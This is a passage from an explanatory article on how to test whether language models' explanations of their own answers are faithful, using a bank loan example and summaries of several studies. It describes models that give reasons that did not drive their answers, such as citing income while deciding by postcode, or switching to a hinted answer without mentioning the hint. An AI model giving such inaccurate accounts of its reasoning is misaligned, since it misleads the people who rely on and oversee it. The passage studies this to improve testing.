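Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. The study measured minimality by *closeness*, which is one minus the ratio of the number of edits to the length of the longer text. Most edits kept well over half of the text, but closeness does not show whether a smaller edit would have worked. A model can also turn a negative review positive by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which requires information about film reviews but little about the model itself.

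When the models had to list the important words first, an average of 63% of their edits changed the answer, compared with 62% for a plain request and 65% when the model could still see its original answer. For the largest Qwen model, listing the words lowered the rate on film reviews from 94% to 83%.

### Why both sets of findings can be true

Suppose a loan model approves every applicant with an income of 48,000 or more and rejects the rest. It explains a rejection at 20,000 by saying that the income is low. This explanation helps a reader predict that the model will reject an applicant at 25,000 and approve one at 90,000, so the NSG is positive. If the applicant asks what income would have changed the decision, the model answers "90,000", which is valid but far from minimal. If the applicant asks for the smallest change, it answers "30,000", which is wrong.

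The explanation correctly identifies the fact that matters and the direction of its effect, but the model cannot report the threshold. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests whether explanations improve predictions on average, which they can do even if many predictions are still wrong. The 2025 experiments by Mayne and colleagues test whether a model can locate the exact point where its answer changes. A bank could reasonably use the first result to justify reading its model's explanations, but it should not tell an applicant that an income of 30,000 would be enough without running the model on the application with that income.

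### Predicting without causing

Suppose another loan model uses only the postcode. It rejects everyone from the north of a city, approves everyone from the south, and always gives low income as its reason for a rejection. The bank has 500 applicants from each area. In the north, 90% have low incomes, and in the south, 10% do.

A reader who believes the explanation will expect the model to reject applicants with low incomes and approve those with adequate incomes. That prediction is correct for 450 applicants in each area, or 90% overall. The next table assumes that a reader without the explanation guesses at random.

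| Cases the reader predicts | Accuracy without the reason | Accuracy with the reason | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real applicants | 50% | 90% | 0.8 |
| The same applicants with only the income changed | 50% | 0% | −1 |
| The same applicants with only the postcode changed | 50% | 0% | −1 |

Suppose a model judges applicants by postcode but gives income as its reason. Income makes no difference to any of its decisions, but the stated reason still predicts decisions about real applicants very well, only because income and postcode usually go together. Mayne and colleagues took their changed questions from real data to keep them realistic, so related facts can change together in the test as they do in life. Limiting most changes to two features reduces this problem but does not remove it.

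A reason can also affect an answer without helping much to predict other answers. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the single word with the largest measured influence on an answer barely helped GPT-5-mini predict the next answer. And if a reader already assumes that banks reject people with low incomes, hearing that the model rejected someone for a low income won't improve the reader's predictions, even if income was the only thing that affected the answer.

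## Checking that the test measures what it claims

A bank can choose a contrast, add control edits and do enough runs, yet still measure something other than the effect of the low income. The edit may do more than remove the cited fact, or the score may depend on something other than faithfulness. Researchers have started to check for both problems, mainly by running the tests on models whose reasons they already know.

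### What else an edit can change

Suppose the application lists an income of 20,000 and, later, repayments of 36% of income. If the bank changes only the income to 60,000, the application contradicts itself, and the model may reject it for that reason. If the bank also changes 36% to 12%, the application is consistent, but two facts have changed. The simplest solution is to delete the percentage from every version, including the original.

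Edits written by language models often change too much or too little. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 900 counterfactuals that six models wrote from clinical cases and found that only 228 were valid. Of the 672 failures, 57% did not cross the intended decision boundary, and 26% changed the case too broadly. A tester who uses a model to write edits should therefore read a sample of them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that unnatural text can also make a model refuse to answer, which a careless tester might count as a changed decision. They warn that machine-written edits can contain hidden patterns that the tested model responds to, such as a style like its own. The model could then approve an application because of how the new line is written.

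A model may also notice that the text has been edited. The bank can check by showing the model an original and an edited application in a separate conversation and asking which one was edited. If the model usually picks correctly, the edit is detectable, though this doesn't prove that noticing it affected the decision. A good control edit is about as easy to detect as the test edit.

### The second answer is a new decision

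When the bank asks again, the new decision might have differed from the first even without an edit. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, show how much this can matter. They gave two small models mathematics problems, then repeated those each model got wrong, adding a hint that pointed to the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in 185 cases, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 70.

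The hint may have been unnecessary in many of these cases, even though they look like clear examples of an unstated influence. When Angdembay and colleagues asked Llama again without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems. Llama failed two further attempts in a row in only 25% of its cases, and Qwen in only 29%. The researchers therefore interpret each case only as a difference between two particular runs.

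Rerunning the unedited application reveals such chance changes, but it can't show that the model handled the edited application the same way it handled the original, since the model could apply different rules to low and adequate incomes. A test therefore supports a claim about how the model treats applications like this one. Applying that claim to the original rejection is reasonable if the unedited application gets the same answer nearly every time, but much harder to justify if it doesn't.

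### The self-consistency objection

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues that most tests of faithfulness measure only *self-consistency*. A faithful explanation matches the process inside the model that produced the answer, but these tests don't examine that process. They change the prompt or the reasoning and check whether the new outputs fit with the old ones. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce answers and explanations by separate processes whose outputs happen to agree.

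For example, one part of the loan model might reject applicants with low incomes. Another part might have learned from bank letters to write "because the income is low" whenever a rejected applicant has a low income. The explanation would fit the decisions in every test, even though the model didn't use any information about its decision process to write it.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. The table gives the share of explanations that six of the tests counted as faithful when the models judged how two sentences were related.

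| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 52% | 58% |
| Planted hints | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2 is an old, weak model whose answers mostly stayed the same after the edits. Tests with planted hints or paraphrasing count an unchanged answer as a pass, while tests with early answering, filler tokens or added mistakes count it as a failure. Because of this, GPT-2 got perfect scores on some tests and zeros on others. So these tests don't measure a single property, and readers learn very little from a "faithfulness score" if the report doesn't name the test.

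Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called *CC-SHAP*, which needs no specially written edits. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each token of the prompt contributes to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. It divides each contribution by the total size of all the contributions, then computes the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 1 when they have the same proportions. Suppose the loan model's answer depends 10% on income, 10% on credit history and 80% on postcode, while its explanation depends 70%, 20% and 10% on them. The score is

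(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.81 × 0.73) ≈ 0.28

where 0.81 and 0.73 are the lengths of the two sets treated as vectors. A low score suggests that the explanation draws on different facts from the answer. But Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP also measures only self-consistency. It works by masking parts of the prompt and recording how the output probabilities change, so it doesn't examine the internal process either.

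### Replies to the objection

The best reply is to make a weaker claim. In the example with two separate routes, "because the income is low" is still true in the sense that matters to the applicant, because a higher income would have changed the decision. A but-for claim is about what the model would do in other circumstances, so the right way to test the claim is to run the model in those circumstances. Siegel and colleagues likewise use input edits to measure explanatory faithfulness, which doesn't require the answer to depend on the explanation.

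The objection does hold against stronger claims. The bank can't tell from answers alone whether its model checks income first or always checks both facts. To claim that the model "rejected the applicant without considering the credit history", the bank needs evidence from inside the model.

Another reply is that intervention tests measure more than whether an output is coherent. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has models write a structured intermediate result, and a fixed rule determines the correct decision from that result. It first checks whether the model's decision follows from the intermediate result, then changes the result and checks whether the decision changes accordingly. A model that passes only the first check may be reaching its decision directly from the prompt. In the benchmark by Han and colleagues, Qwen3-32B's unedited outputs were consistent about 99% of the time, but it scored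 lower when the testers planted a flawed argument.

This reply only partly succeeds. Parcalabescu and Frank use "self-consistency" to include consistency between outputs before and after an edit, and a model that produces its answer and its explanation by separate internal routes could still pass such a test. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) accepts the narrower goal of self-consistency and trains models for it directly.

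### Do existing tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations of their own answers. They say the tests depend on three assumptions, which they take from the researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg.

The bank compares a model with itself and concludes only that a fact made a difference, so its test doesn't need the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that randomness breaks this assumption. It also fails when two loan models give identical answers by different processes.

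Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Language models' sensitivity to trivial edits breaks this assumption too. To account for this, the bank needs only a control edit that disturbs the model about as much as the test edit does, and it can try several. If harmless edits produce rejection rates from 85% to 95%, a 90% rejection rate with a higher income doesn't show whether income made a difference.

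The last assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The loan model violates the second part of this assumption, which is a good reason not to add up the effects of single edits, but the bank can still change both facts together. Herrewijnen and colleagues instead argue that a model may answer from its training rather than from the input. If the answer stayed the same after an edit for that reason, it would be evidence against the explanation, not against the test.

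They also doubt that a model has any access to the process that produced its answer. If they are right, many explanations should fail the tests, but those failures wouldn't make the tests unsuitable. Their strongest point is the warning about unnatural and machine-written edits, because repeating the runs doesn't remove that problem. They agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so a bank that wants to use its model's explanations still has to test them somehow.

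### Explanations of known faithfulness

A test should at least be able to reject a false explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this a condition for any check, and cites earlier work showing that a method explains nothing about a model if its output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights. The bank could run a similar check by scoring its model's explanations against the decisions of an unrelated model. If the score hardly falls, the test does not measure anything specific to the bank's model.

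A more demanding check uses pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it gives the more faithful explanation of a pair the better score. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extend this to written explanations. To know which explanation is faithful, they change what a model believes:

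1. They take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. They make two altered copies of a model. One treats Rihanna as a researcher and the other treats her as a lawyer, so both should answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. They write an explanation to match each copy.
4. They give both explanations to one copy and check whether the metric scores the matching one higher.

The main experiments altered the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. The table summarises the eight results for each metric. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

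| Metric | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Filler tokens | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

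No metric reliably beat guessing. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight combinations of model and task. On multi-step questions, no metric did significantly better than chance.

The scores near zero are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear, because a metric gets credit only if it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. The first two metrics give coarse results and usually tie. With inserted words, ties were probably unavoidable, because the explanations were written in advance and neither could mention a random new word. The same rule lowers the score of any metric that gives a yes-or-no result. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-token metric scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded the change in probability.

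The "known" labels can also be wrong. If an alteration works, the matching explanation should be more predictable to the model than the other one. This was true for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogies. CC-SHAP's highest and lowest scores both come from the analogies, so neither deserves much weight.

The bank could run a similar check on its own test. It would instruct one copy of the loan model to reject applicants only for low income, and another only for short credit histories. Both should reject the original application. The bank would first use the four versions of the application to confirm that each copy follows its rule, and then see whether its test accepts "because the income is low" for the first copy but not for the second.

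### Comparing scores with human labels

Angdembay and colleagues instead compared automatic scores with human judgements from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), in which experts labelled models' reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. One score is the average change in the answer's probability when each step of the reasoning is removed in turn. A larger change is supposed to mean more faithful reasoning.

The score tended to rate unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning, with the faithful one rated higher in only 35% of pairs containing one of each. Angdembay and colleagues suggest this is because a model that really solved a problem can work out a missing step again and keep its answer, while an answer that rests on a contrived argument changes when part of it is removed. Assuming that reasoning with a wrong answer was unfaithful gave the right order 70% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge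 the reasoning, got the order right 78% of the time, though it was less accurate when the answer was wrong.

Human labels are a doubtful standard, however. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that people cannot judge faithfulness because they cannot see how the model reached its answer. The annotators could probably also see whether each answer was correct, which may have influenced them. Until July 2026, the collection's documentation also reversed the meanings of some labels. The result is a good reason not to treat sensitivity to deleted steps as proof of faithfulness, but it doesn't establish the opposite.

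### Does improving one score improve the others?

If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its results on the rest. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a framework called FaithMATE to check this. A model writes several chains of thought for each question, and one metric scores them. The researchers then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and evaluate the trained model with the other metrics.

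The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, one on school science and one on logic. The six metrics were Lanham and colleagues' four tests, CC-SHAP, and the test that erases the knowledge behind a step. The table shows how often one metric improved after a model was trained on a different one.

| Trained on | Measured with | Improved |
|---|---|---|
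| One of the four text tests | Another of the four, science | 45 of 72 |
| One of the four text tests | Another of the four, logic | 51 of 72 |
| One of the four text tests | Erasing knowledge | 40 of 48 |
| Erasing knowledge | The four text tests and CC-SHAP, science | 24 of 30 |
| Erasing knowledge | The four text tests and CC-SHAP, logic | 23 of 25 |

The metrics have something in common, since they improved together more often than the roughly half of the time expected of unrelated scores. But some conflict, as training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on paraphrasing if it keeps its answer when the wording changes, while the other text tests reward it for changing its answer when the text changes. Greater sensitivity to the text can therefore raise those scores and lower the paraphrasing score.

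Even if the metrics agreed, that would not show that they measure faithfulness. Early answering and filler tokens both give a higher score when removing the reasoning greatly lowers the answer's probability. A model that relies more on its written reasoning will do better on both, whether or not that reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. Sun and colleagues say that they are not validating the metrics. For a bank, this means that a supplier who improved a model's score on one test still has to run the others.

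### Planting a reason by training

Researchers can also train a model to have a reason that they know exactly. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, chooses between flats that differ in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight from −100 to +100 for each feature and used the weights to generate 50 choices. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices, without including the weights in the training data.

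The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report the weights.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights and the model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
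| Estimated weights and reports by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Estimated weights and reports after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The numbers are correlations. The untrained models' reports were nearly useless, so the trained models were not just guessing what people usually want in a flat. For the last row, the researchers taught the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. These results are evidence that models can sometimes report accurately on their own decisions, but they don't show how.

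The first row matters most for designing a test. Varying the facts and recording the models' choices recovered the planted weights well, and much better than asking the models did at first. This is direct evidence that such a test can find a known reason.

This evidence comes from an easy case, though. Each choice depended on a weighted sum of five features, so each feature's effect was independent of the others, unlike the effect of income in the loan example. The models also reported general weights instead of explaining a particular decision.

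Artificial examples can also be poor substitutes for natural ones. Angdembay and colleagues instructed seven models to write arguments for answers they had been given, and trained simple classifiers to recognise when a model was doing this from its internal states. The classifiers worked on all seven models, but in the two with human-labelled examples, they did not reliably recognise the reasoning that people had called unfaithful. Classifiers trained on the unmentioned hints did somewhat better, but only for some combinations of model and question. Cheah and colleagues add that labels made for one model can't just be reused for another, or for the same model after more training, because faithfulness depends on the model's own decisions.

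A bank should therefore require, at a minimum, that its test find a rule the bank has planted. If the test misses that rule, the bank has no grounds to trust it on ordinary decisions. Even a test that finds the rule may still fail on reasons that overlap or replace one another.

### What to report

A tester who checks many facts is likely to find some apparent effects by chance. If the bank tests 20 irrelevant facts with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Holm correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The bank should decide before the first run which comparisons it will count.

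| Item | In the loan example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The low income made a difference to the rejection | Treating a result about one fact as proof that the whole explanation is faithful |
| Contrast | An income of 60,000, chosen in advance | Trying figures until one changes the answer |
| Background cases | Short and long credit histories | Calling a fact irrelevant when another fact was also enough |
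| Measure | Probability difference, with both rejection rates | Changing the ranking of reasons by changing the formula |
| Controls | Unedited repeats, and a harmless edit in the same place | Crediting the income with the effects of chance, position or wording |
| Readout | The written decision, with a sample checked by hand | Counting a parser's errors as changed decisions |
| Number of runs | About 700 of each edited version for a difference of 4 points | Mistaking a small sample for evidence of no effect |
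| Reasons joined by "and" | Each part removed alone, all together, and after the others | Giving credit to an idle conjunct |
| Multiple comparisons | Every comparison made, and the correction used | Reporting a chance result as a discovery |
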